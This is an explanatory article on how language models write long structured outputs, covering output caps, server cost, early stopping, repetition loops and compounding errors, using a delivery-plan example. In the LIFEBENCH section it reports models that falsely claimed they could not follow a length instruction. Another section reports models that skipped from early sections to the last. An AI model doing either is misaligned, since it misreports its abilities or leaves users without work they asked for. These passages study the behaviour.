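# Writing long structured outputs with language models: one pass or many smaller steps

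## What does it mean to write a long output in one pass or in parts?

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could come after the words it is given. People use these models to write long structured documents, such as schedules, tables and computer programs. The model can write the whole document in one response. Alternatively, a programmer can split the job into pieces, have the model write each piece in a separate call, and join the results, or give part of the job to a different kind of program. Researchers have argued for both approaches, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a model produces text.

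### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text that each have an ID number. *Tokens*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude averages about 3.5 characters in English, but this varies by language.

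To write, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model picks "all", adds it to the text, and runs the same computation again on the longer text to get "the". Models that work this way, including GPT, Claude and Llama, are *autoregressive*. Formally, the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is a product with one factor per token:

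$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdot P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The text begins with the user's prompt, so each new token depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written.

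An autoregressive model cannot revise a token after choosing it, according to *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025). Every later token depends on that choice, right or wrong, so mistakes can spread and accumulate in a long text. A diffusion language model instead starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over several passes. A later pass can change an early token, but each pass has to process the entire sequence again. Autoregressive models remain the dominant kind, according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

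A model writes one word at a time, but according to Anthropic's *What happens when you talk to AI?*, it doesn't think that way, and the computation behind an early token can take account of where the text is heading. A model can also correct an earlier mistake further down ("truck 3 should have gone to depot 5 first"). A human reader will make sense of the correction, but a program that reads the output line by line generally won't.

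Many current models avoid part of the problem by writing *reasoning tokens*, in which they work through the task before answering. The model can draft something, find a fault and draft it again. The faulty draft remains in the reasoning, but the answer doesn't have to copy it.

Reasoning tokens take up room, though. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. This includes the response it is writing, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The *context load* is the number of tokens the model has in front of it at a given step, which may be far smaller than the window. The provider or the user also sets an *output cap*, the most tokens allowed in one response. A response that reaches the cap stops there, even if it is unfinished, which is called *truncation*. Reasoning normally counts against the cap. A sample usage record in OpenAI's guide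 *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were everything else. A response can even reach the cap before the model has written any visible text, and the customer still pays for it.

### A delivery plan of 200 actions

Suppose a firm has four trucks and 40 packages spread over about a dozen depots, and wants a list of actions that gets every package to its destination. The only actions are loading a package, driving a truck and unloading a package. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains planning with a smaller version of this problem, in which the whole plan is to load a package, drive to London and unload it.

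Suppose 36 of the packages each ride in one truck and four change trucks at a central depot. That makes 44 loadings and 44 unloadings, and with 112 drives the plan comes to 200 actions. In the notation of *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014), one line might read load-truck(t3,b17,l5), which means put package 17 on truck 3 at depot 5. Two hundred such lines run to about 4,000 characters, or some 1,100 tokens at 3.5 characters each. The true figure is probably higher, since codes and brackets break into more tokens per character than ordinary prose does. The plan is still only a couple of pages long, and the reasoning before it could easily be longer.

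The plan is hard to write because its lines have to agree with one another. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, which says that a plan solves a planning problem if the conditions for the first action hold at the start, the conditions for each later action hold in the state left by the one before it, and the goal holds after the last. Suppose line 57 loads package 17 onto truck 3 at depot 5, but line 49 sent truck 3 to depot 12 and no line brought it back. Then line 57 is impossible, and so is the later line that unloads package 17, because the package never got on the truck. The plan is invalid even if the other 198 lines are correct. A plan can also fail by leaving out a package, in which case every action is legal but the goal isn't met. A *plan validator* is a program that checks for both kinds of failure.

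An output is *structured* in this sense if its parts constrain each other, so one error can invalidate the whole. Calling a function by the wrong name can break a program, and a budget fails if its totals don't match its rows. A slip in one chapter doesn't invalidate a novel. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) write in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* that cutting a long output into segments and assessing each one works best for structured outputs and less well for narrative. To assess a segment of the delivery plan, though, a checker also has to know where the trucks and packages were when the segment began.

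How much a single error matters depends on who or what uses the output. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, acknowledge the objection that large real-world tasks may still succeed despite a few errors. A dispatcher who spots the problem at line 57 can phone the driver, but software that runs the plan automatically may stop.

### Five ways to produce it

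In *single-pass generation*, the prompt contains the map, the starting positions and the destinations, and the model returns all 200 lines in one response, with no outside check or restart. When it gets to line 57, the model has to work out where truck 3 is from the truck's starting position and the lines already written, unless it kept a running record in its reasoning.

Now suppose the user asks for ten actions at a time in one conversation, and gets the plan in 20 turns. This is a *single growing context*. Each response becomes part of the input to the next turn, so when the model writes line 191, its context includes the prompt and all 190 earlier lines. The context load is therefore no lower than in a single pass. However, the output cap now applies to each turn separately, so the total can be much longer than one response allows, though the context window still limits the whole conversation.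 The user or a validator can also step in between turns. If the validator reports that line 57 is impossible, the model can replace it before writing anything that depends on it.

The boundary is a little blurry in practice. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in context by default and older ones drop it, so "everything so far" can mean different things. Anthropic also offers *compaction*, which replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary. The model then no longer has the original text of that part, or any details the summary left out.

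In *decomposition*, separate calls solve separate subtasks, each with a fresh, shorter context instead of a shared one. In one version, the first call writes only an outline: truck 1 takes packages 1 to 11 round the northern depots, truck 2 takes the next batch along the coast, and so on. Four more calls then each turn one truck's share into about 50 actions. This is *hierarchical decomposition*, because the plan exists at two levels of detail. Recursive methods go further and let a call split its share again if it is too large.

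Whether the four calls can run independently depends on whether any packages change trucks. *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parallel decomposition, where calls solve sub-problems independently, from sequential decomposition, where each call's output feeds the next. Parallel decomposition suits trucks that never exchange packages. But if truck 1 drops package 8 at the central depot for truck 2 to collect, the call that writes truck 2's actions needs that information, and whoever joins the lists has to put the drop before the collection. Otherwise the combined plan can be invalid even if each truck's list is sensible on its own.

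Planning in levels is decades older than language models. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) described ABSTRIPS, a problem solver that worked through successively finer levels of detail. A related approach repeatedly breaks compound tasks, such as "deliver package 8", into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Georgievski and Aiello trace this approach to NOAH, a 1975 planner.

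The most extreme decomposition uses one call per action. Each call receives the current position of every truck and package, along with the destinations, and returns one action and the new state. A program saves the action and puts the new state into the next prompt. Meyerson and colleagues write the contrast with a single pass formally. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the task, $\phi$ a template that turns a task or a state into a prompt, and $\psi_a$ a procedure that extracts actions from a response. A single pass draws all $s$ actions at once:

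$$a_1, \dots, a_s \sim (\psi_a \circ M \circ \phi)(x)$$

With one action per call, the process starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats three operations, where $r_{i+1}$ is the model's response and $\psi_x$ extracts the new state from it:

$$r_{i+1} \sim M(\phi(x_i)), \qquad a_{i+1} = \psi_a(r_{i+1}), \qquad x_{i+1} = \psi_x(r_{i+1})$$

Between these two extremes, a model can write $m$ actions per call, so the delivery plan takes $200/m$ calls. Meyerson and colleagues choose $m = 1$ because a model writing action $i$ in a single pass is burdened by all the text it produced for the earlier actions, while a model that sees only the current state is not. With $m = 1$, the input to the delivery plan's 200th call is about as long as the input to its first.

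The drawback is that each call now depends on the *handoff*, meaning whatever the previous call passes to it. If call 49 returns a state with truck 3 at the wrong depot, call 50 has no history to check it against. The state also has to contain everything the next call needs. A list of positions doesn't record that truck 2 is on its way to collect package 8, so without some strategy in the prompt, the next call may well send truck 2 somewhere else.

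The last approach takes the choice of actions away from the model. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the model translates the problem description into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal language for such problems. A *symbolic planner*, a search program with no language model in it, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the model translates the result back into ordinary language. A person has to supply the rules for loading, driving and unloading beforehand. The model mostly has to state the facts correctly: which trucks exist, where each package is, and where it has to go. If the model omits package 23, the planner may return a plan that correctly delivers the other 39 packages but leaves that one out.

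### Planning, execution and length

When a model fails to produce the delivery plan, it isn't obvious what it failed at. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines *planning* as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and *execution* as carrying out those steps. For the delivery firm, planning means deciding which truck takes which package and which depot comes next. Execution here means keeping track of where each truck and its packages are after every drive, so that the next line of the plan is consistent with those positions. Other writers use "execution" for actions in the outside world. *Output length* is the number of tokens the model has to write.

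A task can have one of these difficulties without the others. If the model is given a finished route sheet and asked for the 200 lines, the planning is done, but it still has to do the bookkeeping and a lot of writing. If it is asked for a short program that prints the 200 lines, the routes are as hard to choose as before, but the model writes far less and a computer does the bookkeeping. If it is asked only for the best first action, the answer is one line long, but finding it may take as much looking ahead as the whole plan. So a model that fails at line 120 may have chosen bad routes, lost track of a truck or run out of tokens. Each problem needs a different remedy, and splitting the task into smaller calls won't necessarily help with bad routes.

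In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against a related confusion between the number of steps a task needs and the number of tokens a model can attend to. The delivery plan needs 200 actions no matter how it is produced, but a model that writes one action per call never needs a long context.

Sinha and colleagues measure execution with *step accuracy*, which is how often the model gets from one state to the next correctly, regardless of whether the earlier state was right. If the model has wrongly recorded truck 3 at depot 12, then drives it to depot 14 and records it there, that step counts as correct. *Task accuracy* is stricter: it is how often the model completes a given number of steps without a mistake. The model's *horizon length* is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. A model with a horizon length of 200 on this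 kind of task would get the whole delivery plan right in about half its attempts.

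## How long a response can a model write, and what sets the limit?

Several things can stop a model from writing all 200 lines of the delivery plan. The provider caps the length of a response, and it has a reason to keep the cap low because long responses take up memory and time on its servers. The model may also have learned in training to write much less than the cap allows. Whatever the cap, a model sometimes stops halfway through the job or gets stuck repeating itself.

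### The provider's cap

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens and an output cap of 128,000 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same output cap for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini models* lists about half that for Gemini 3 Pro, the generation before Gemini 4. All of these caps are far higher than those of early 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 models could read 200,000 tokens but write only 4,096.

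| Model | Context window or input limit (tokens) | Output cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 32,000 |
| Claude 3 models | 200,000 | 4,096 |

At 3.5 characters per token, 128,000 tokens would hold about 22,000 lines of the delivery plan, or 11,000 if the codes and brackets take twice as many tokens as prose. A 128,000-token response costs $5.12 on either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, since both companies charge $40 per million output tokens.

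OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The output limit also covers reasoning, which can be long. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, according to figures that Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite in *SnowballCost*. At that rate, a 128,000-token limit would leave about 105,000 tokens for the answer. Users of Fable 5.2 can't turn reasoning off to free up that space.

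The caps don't seem to match how much each model can write. OpenAI's *Models* lists the same cap of 128,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna, which costs 50 cents. Anthropic has also set different caps for the same model depending on how the customer sends the request. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cap of 300,000 output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models on the company's batch service, which handles requests that don't need an immediate reply. That is more than twice the highest cap on immediate replies, so the lower cap probably has as much to do with running the servers as with the model.

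An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no provider to impose a cap. Developers still publish a maximum output length, but Feng and colleagues call it "a trained recommendation, not an architectural cap" and treat the context window as the real limit, which is about a million tokens for recent models such as DeepSeek-V4. They had a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, write a million tokens in one response by blocking the token that ends a response. They were measuring cost, so the quality of the text didn't matter.

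### The length learned in training

In 2024 the output cap often made no difference, because models stopped long before they reached it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of between 1,000 and 30,000 words, such as an article on the Roman Empire. They set the cap as high as they could and checked that it had not cut any response short. Every model's longest responses were around 2,000 words. As requests rose above 10,000 words, the average response got shorter, because the models refused more often.

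Bai and colleagues suspected that the limit came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example requests paired with good responses. If none of the examples ran past 2,000 words, the model might never have learned to write more, even though its earlier training included much longer texts. To test this, they trained GLM-4-9B on three versions of a set of 180,000 examples, from which they had removed responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The longest outputs of the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

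The 500-word version had lost more than a quarter of its examples, so its model might have done worse because it had less data overall. That can't explain the gap between the other two models. The 1,000-word version kept 98 per cent of the examples and the 2,000-word version kept 99.9 per cent, and this difference of fewer than one example in fifty doubled the length of what the model wrote.

Bai and colleagues therefore added 6,000 examples with responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data. They produced these with AgentWrite, a method that has a model write a text paragraph by paragraph from an outline. Models trained on the enlarged set could write more than 10,000 words in a single response. The delivery plan is well short of 2,000 words, so its length alone wouldn't have stopped a 2024 model from writing it, though a plan of a thousand actions might have been too long.

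A year later models could write more, but they were still poor at hitting a target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *LIFEBENCH*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese. They combined each task with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which gives 10,800 requests. Their basic measure is the *length deviation*, the gap between the actual and the requested length as a fraction of the requested length:

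$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{constraint}}}{L_{\text{constraint}}}$$

An average of these can mislead, since one response that is too long cancels another that is too short. So Zhang and colleagues convert each deviation into a *length score* between 0 and 100. For an "equal to" instruction the score is

$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0 \\ 100\, e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

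A response 20 per cent too long scores 67 out of 100, and one 20 per cent too short scores 37. Zhang and colleagues penalise short responses more on the grounds that a reader can delete surplus text but can't supply what is missing. Because they chose the constants in the formula by hand, the scores are useful for ranking models but aren't percentages of correct responses or of anything else.

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed the target by 13 per cent on average. Scores were much lower for longer targets, and no model consistently scored over 40 at 4,096 words and above.

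Zhang and colleagues then asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the model's advertised maximum allowed, if that was fewer. Even in the longest tenth of each model's responses, only seven models met the request, all from the Claude and Qwen families. Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models could not have met it because their output caps were too low for the number of words requested. The other models that failed stopped far short of their caps. In some responses, the model falsely wrote that it could not follow the instruction.

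Models miss long targets partly because they are bad at counting their own words. When Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count to the end of its text, models that fell short of a long target tended to report more words than they had written. Raising the input from 1,000 to 8,000 words also lowered the length score by 13.6 points. A length instruction might similarly have less effect as a single context grows, although Zhang and colleagues tested only single requests.

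The models in this benchmark date from 2023 to 2025, and the newest reasoning models did best, so current models may well do better. The tasks were also things like essays, stories and summaries, where the text so far doesn't show how much is left to write. But in the delivery plan, the model can check which packages have yet to arrive.

### Memory and time on the server

A long response takes a lot of computation and memory because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a *key* and a *value*. The key determines how relevant that token is to the one the model is about to write, and the value is the information it contributes if it is relevant. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server computes them once and stores them in the *key-value cache*, which grows with every token.

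Its size is easy to work out. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation. Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kilobytes, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. The delivery plan's 1,100 tokens come to about 0.36 gigabytes. A response of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 gigabytes. Feng and colleagues' estimates for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, imply the same amount per token. That model's own parameters take up about 144 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, but one copy of them serves every request on the machine, while each response needs a cache of its own. Some newer models have a hybrid design in which the cache grows in only some of the layers,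 which makes it smaller.

The cache costs time as well as space. To write one token, the server has to read all the model's parameters and the whole cache from memory. The first takes the same time at every step, but the second takes longer as the cache grows. Adding this up over a response of $L$ tokens gives the formula that Feng and colleagues fitted to their measurements, leaving out the prompt, which matters little when it is short:

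$$T = cL + dL^2$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on four A800 graphics processors, $c = 5.70 \times 10^{-3}$ seconds and $d = 5.65 \times 10^{-9}$ seconds. With those values, generating 128,000 tokens takes about 14 minutes, and the squared term accounts for only 11 per cent of that. Generating a million tokens takes more than three hours, and the squared term accounts for half. When measured with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, a million-token response took 1.80 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens. With SGLang, a rival program, it took 1.67 times as long.

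So at today's caps, the squared term isn't much of a problem for a response running alone. It becomes a problem when very long responses share a server with ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests at once to a server with eight A800 GPUs running Qwen2.5-72B, and forced 11 of the responses to run to about 128,000 tokens. The 989 ordinary requests had finished after 105 seconds, while the 11 long ones took about three hours.

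Each of the 11 long responses took about three times as long as in a test where only one request in a thousand was long, partly because the server didn't have enough memory to run all 11 at once. By the arithmetic above, 11 caches need about 460 gigabytes, and the server had room for about 400. That estimate comes from a similar test with six long responses, whose caches need about 250 gigabytes and filled 62 per cent of the available space.

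The provider also loses money while the long responses finish. The server produced about 3,700 tokens per second while handling ordinary requests, because each reading of the model's parameters yielded a token for every request in progress. When only the long responses remained, output fell to about 130 tokens per second. At $10 per million tokens, for example, income would drop from $133 an hour to less than $5, while the machine would cost the same to run.

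Feng and colleagues express this as a *loss length*, beyond which a response costs more than it earns. If $r$ is the price per token and $\kappa$ the cost of the server per second, then a response running alone earns $rL$ and costs $\kappa(cL + dL^2)$. It makes a profit only while

$$L < \frac{r/\kappa - c}{d}$$

They don't give a figure for it because prices and hardware costs differ between providers. Very long requests barely slow other customers' requests overall. When requests arrived at random over 15 minutes and 1 per cent of them were very long, the median ordinary request took 11.7 seconds instead of 11.3. But ordinary requests that arrived in the last three minutes, when the caches had grown, took 17.6 seconds.

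These tests ran on single servers without smarter scheduling of the long requests, so a large provider can surely do better. The results are consistent with Anthropic's decision to allow longer responses only on its batch service, where a response can take hours without holding anyone up, but they don't prove that cost is why so many caps are set at 128,000.

### Stopping too early, or not at all

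A model ends its response by generating a special end token, and it can do so at the wrong time. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instruction five times and measured how much the length varied, mainly by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. In one test they asked for a story in 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, with a variation of 34 per cent. LongWriter-8B, one of the models Bai and colleagues trained for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words but varied by 45 per cent, so a user could not predict whether a given attempt would be long or short.

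Low variation isn't necessarily a good sign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by less than 2 per cent in the same test, but only because it stopped after two sections every time, at about 176 words. When He and colleagues asked for up to 50 sections, models failed about half the time, and none managed more than 50. Some stopped early and ended with a polite remark. Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one, which would be hard to spot for a reader who checked only the beginning and end of a long document.

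For most of these models, stopping early limited length more than any inability to continue. A method from He and colleagues showed this by changing how the program picks tokens, without changing the model. It blocks the end token until the model has reached the last section, and it makes the next section's heading more likely once the current section is long enough. On the 100-section story, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words without the method and 15,651 with it, with a variation of 14 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of 148 per cent is relative to LongWriter-8B, so it understates this increase. Another model rated the quality at 86.7 per cent, the same as for the short versions. The method only works if the number of sections is set in advance. The exact number of actions in a delivery plan isn't known beforehand, so a program would have to check that every package had arrived before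 letting the model stop.

The tests cover mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Models wrote longer and more consistent responses when asked for structured outputs, such as libraries of Python functions, than when asked for stories. He and colleagues think the fixed format guides the model.

The opposite failure is a response that never ends. A model picks each token based on the text so far, so once it has written the same passage several times, another copy becomes more likely. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) had three open-weight models each attempt 500 competition mathematics problems 30 times, with an output cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 of the 45,000 responses reached the cap. In 25 of those, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition of a block no longer than 2,048 tokens, and in four of the 25 the block was a single token.

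A higher cap would not have helped a response that was still looping. Chen couldn't tell whether it would have let any of the six responses that weren't repeating exactly reach a correct answer. He calculated that lowering the cap to 32,768 tokens would have cut off only seven correct answers in total. Even among responses that ended normally, long ones were generally more likely to be wrong in this experiment. For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the smallest of the three models, the median wrong answer was 9,924 tokens long and the median correct answer 1,833.

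Even rare loops can slow a run considerably. Llama-3.3-70B finished its first 14,989 responses in 31 minutes, then took almost 40 more minutes to finish the last 11. Chen dropped a planned fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, after three hours because it had slowed to about one response a minute. He suspects loops were the cause there too, but he never inspected those responses.

### When the cap spoils the measurement

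Chen scored every response that hit the output cap as wrong. That is reasonable when only 31 of 45,000 responses hit it, but a cap that is too low can make a capable model score badly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and changed only the output cap.

| Output cap (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
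| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token cap, the model failed half of the school mathematics problems because it ran out of space before it reached the answer, so the result understates its ability. When Verma switched on the model's reasoning and kept the same cap, accuracy fell to 8.4 per cent. The reasoning used the entire allowance, and the average answer was zero tokens long.

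Verma advises reporting how many responses hit the cap alongside every score, and raising the cap until almost none do and the score stops improving. Some models may never meet the first condition, because a looping response, like those Chen describes, will reach any cap. Reading the end of the truncated responses helps. If they break off in the middle of sensible work, the cap was too low, whereas if they repeat the same lines, the model had already failed.

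Structured outputs are especially easy to misjudge when they are cut off, because losing the last few lines can invalidate the whole output. This was one issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a solution can run to thousands of moves. Suppose two delivery plans both hit the cap at line 120. One was correct up to that point and needed 80 more lines. In the other, truck 3 had been driving back and forth between depots 5 and 12 since line 60. Each drive is legal, so a plan validator would find no illegal actions in either plan and report that both failed to reach the goal.

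## Why do errors accumulate as an output gets longer?

If a model gets each line of the delivery plan right 99 per cent of the time, it will make an average of two mistakes in 200 lines, and a single mistake can invalidate the plan. A simple formula describes how fast the odds of a correct output fall as the output gets longer. Real models break the formula's assumptions, so they can do better or worse than it predicts.

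### The compounding formula

Let $p$ be the step accuracy. Assume that $p$ is the same at every step, that a mistake at one step has no bearing on the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all $t$ steps right is $p^t$. The horizon length at a success rate $s$ is the number of steps $H$ for which $p^H = s$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

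$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Chance of 200 correct lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 98% |

When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon at 50 per cent is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues see this as good news, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks negligible on a test of single steps but makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the tasks models can complete keep getting longer.

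Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the opposite conclusion in March 2023, on a slide headed "Auto-Regressive LLMs are Doomed". LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in a talk at Harvard, and according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* he was still making it in September 2025. He applies the formula to tokens: if each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The delivery plan's 1,100 tokens would all be right in a third of attempts if $e$ were 0.1 per cent, and in about one in 63,000 if $e$ were 1 per cent.

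### Which mistakes matter, and can the model undo them?

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. Whether models behave as the formula assumes is open to dispute.

One objection is that most tokens barely matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and the nearby words, so a model rarely gets them wrong. They propose separate error rates for the $k$ key tokens and for all the others:

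$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, the chance of success falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies, and if $k$ stops growing, it can level off. Arbuzov and colleagues think this happens in long texts that depend on a limited number of decisions. They offer the model as a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

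The delivery plan is different because every line contains key tokens. A model will seldom misplace a bracket, but each line names a truck, a depot or a package, and a wrong name can ruin the plan. The number of key tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of lines, and the chance of getting the whole plan right still falls exponentially. Measuring errors per line instead of per token just gives a more sensible starting rate.

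A model may also correct itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* noted that a model reasoning in text can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so errors don't only accumulate. Miranda suggests describing this with two states, on track and off track. If the model goes off track with probability $e$ at each step and recovers with probability $r$, then in the long run it is on track for a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the steps. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, that is about 95 per cent, however long the output gets. Miranda proposes testing whether this fits real models better than LeCun's formula, particularly when a program checks their work, but reports no results.

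For the delivery plan, the model has to recover from a mistake while it is still reasoning, because an illegal line 57 in the answer stays illegal even if the model gets every later line right.

Models also miss many chances to recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The study covers only failures, so it leaves out runs where an agent caught the mistake in time, and a language model annotated the runs.

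Error messages help agents correct mistakes. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they overlooked details and left out steps when no error message prompted them. Sending a truck to the wrong depot produces no error message unless a validator checks the plan.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a lookup-and-addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The task tests only execution, because the model gets the plan from the user's words and the knowledge from the dictionary. The researchers ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters,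 100 times each without reasoning tokens.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. By the formula, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per step, so a model that starts near 100 per cent must get worse during the run. The measured accuracy of individual turns did fall as the conversation went on.

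The models were almost perfect over long stretches when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers, so the arithmetic wasn't the problem. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to add a given number to their own running total, which is the same sort of bookkeeping as keeping track of where truck 3 is. It was lower still when they also had to look the number up.

### Self-conditioning

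Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured step accuracy at turn 100, so that an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues raised the share of errors in the history, accuracy dropped even for the largest models. They call this effect, in which a model's past errors make new ones more likely, *self-conditioning*. They explain it by the fact that training teaches a model to continue a text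 in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may make it less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by preventing it from influencing later answers. If the second explanation is right, the protection may be weaker in newer Claude models, which keep earlier reasoning in context by default.

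Some evidence supports the first explanation. The Gemma3 models, which lacked that kind of training, still showed the effect when asked to work step by step. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach correction with less computation than reinforcement learning by inserting artificial mistakes into worked examples and training models to fix them. This barely helped, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. They think reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on its own mistakes.

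Sinha and colleagues also tried remedies that require no training. Asking models to recheck the total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote over several attempts at each turn barely helped. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked much better. This is close to splitting a task into steps and passing only a little information from one to the next, and it works here because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

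Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely within a single response. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models translate a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. Each letter depends only on the matching letter of the input, so earlier mistakes should not affect later letters. The researchers changed letters a model had already written, then had it produce a later letter again. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered its accuracy, and correcting wrong ones raised it by a smaller amount. Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, but 95 per cent of that decline came within the first 67 positions.

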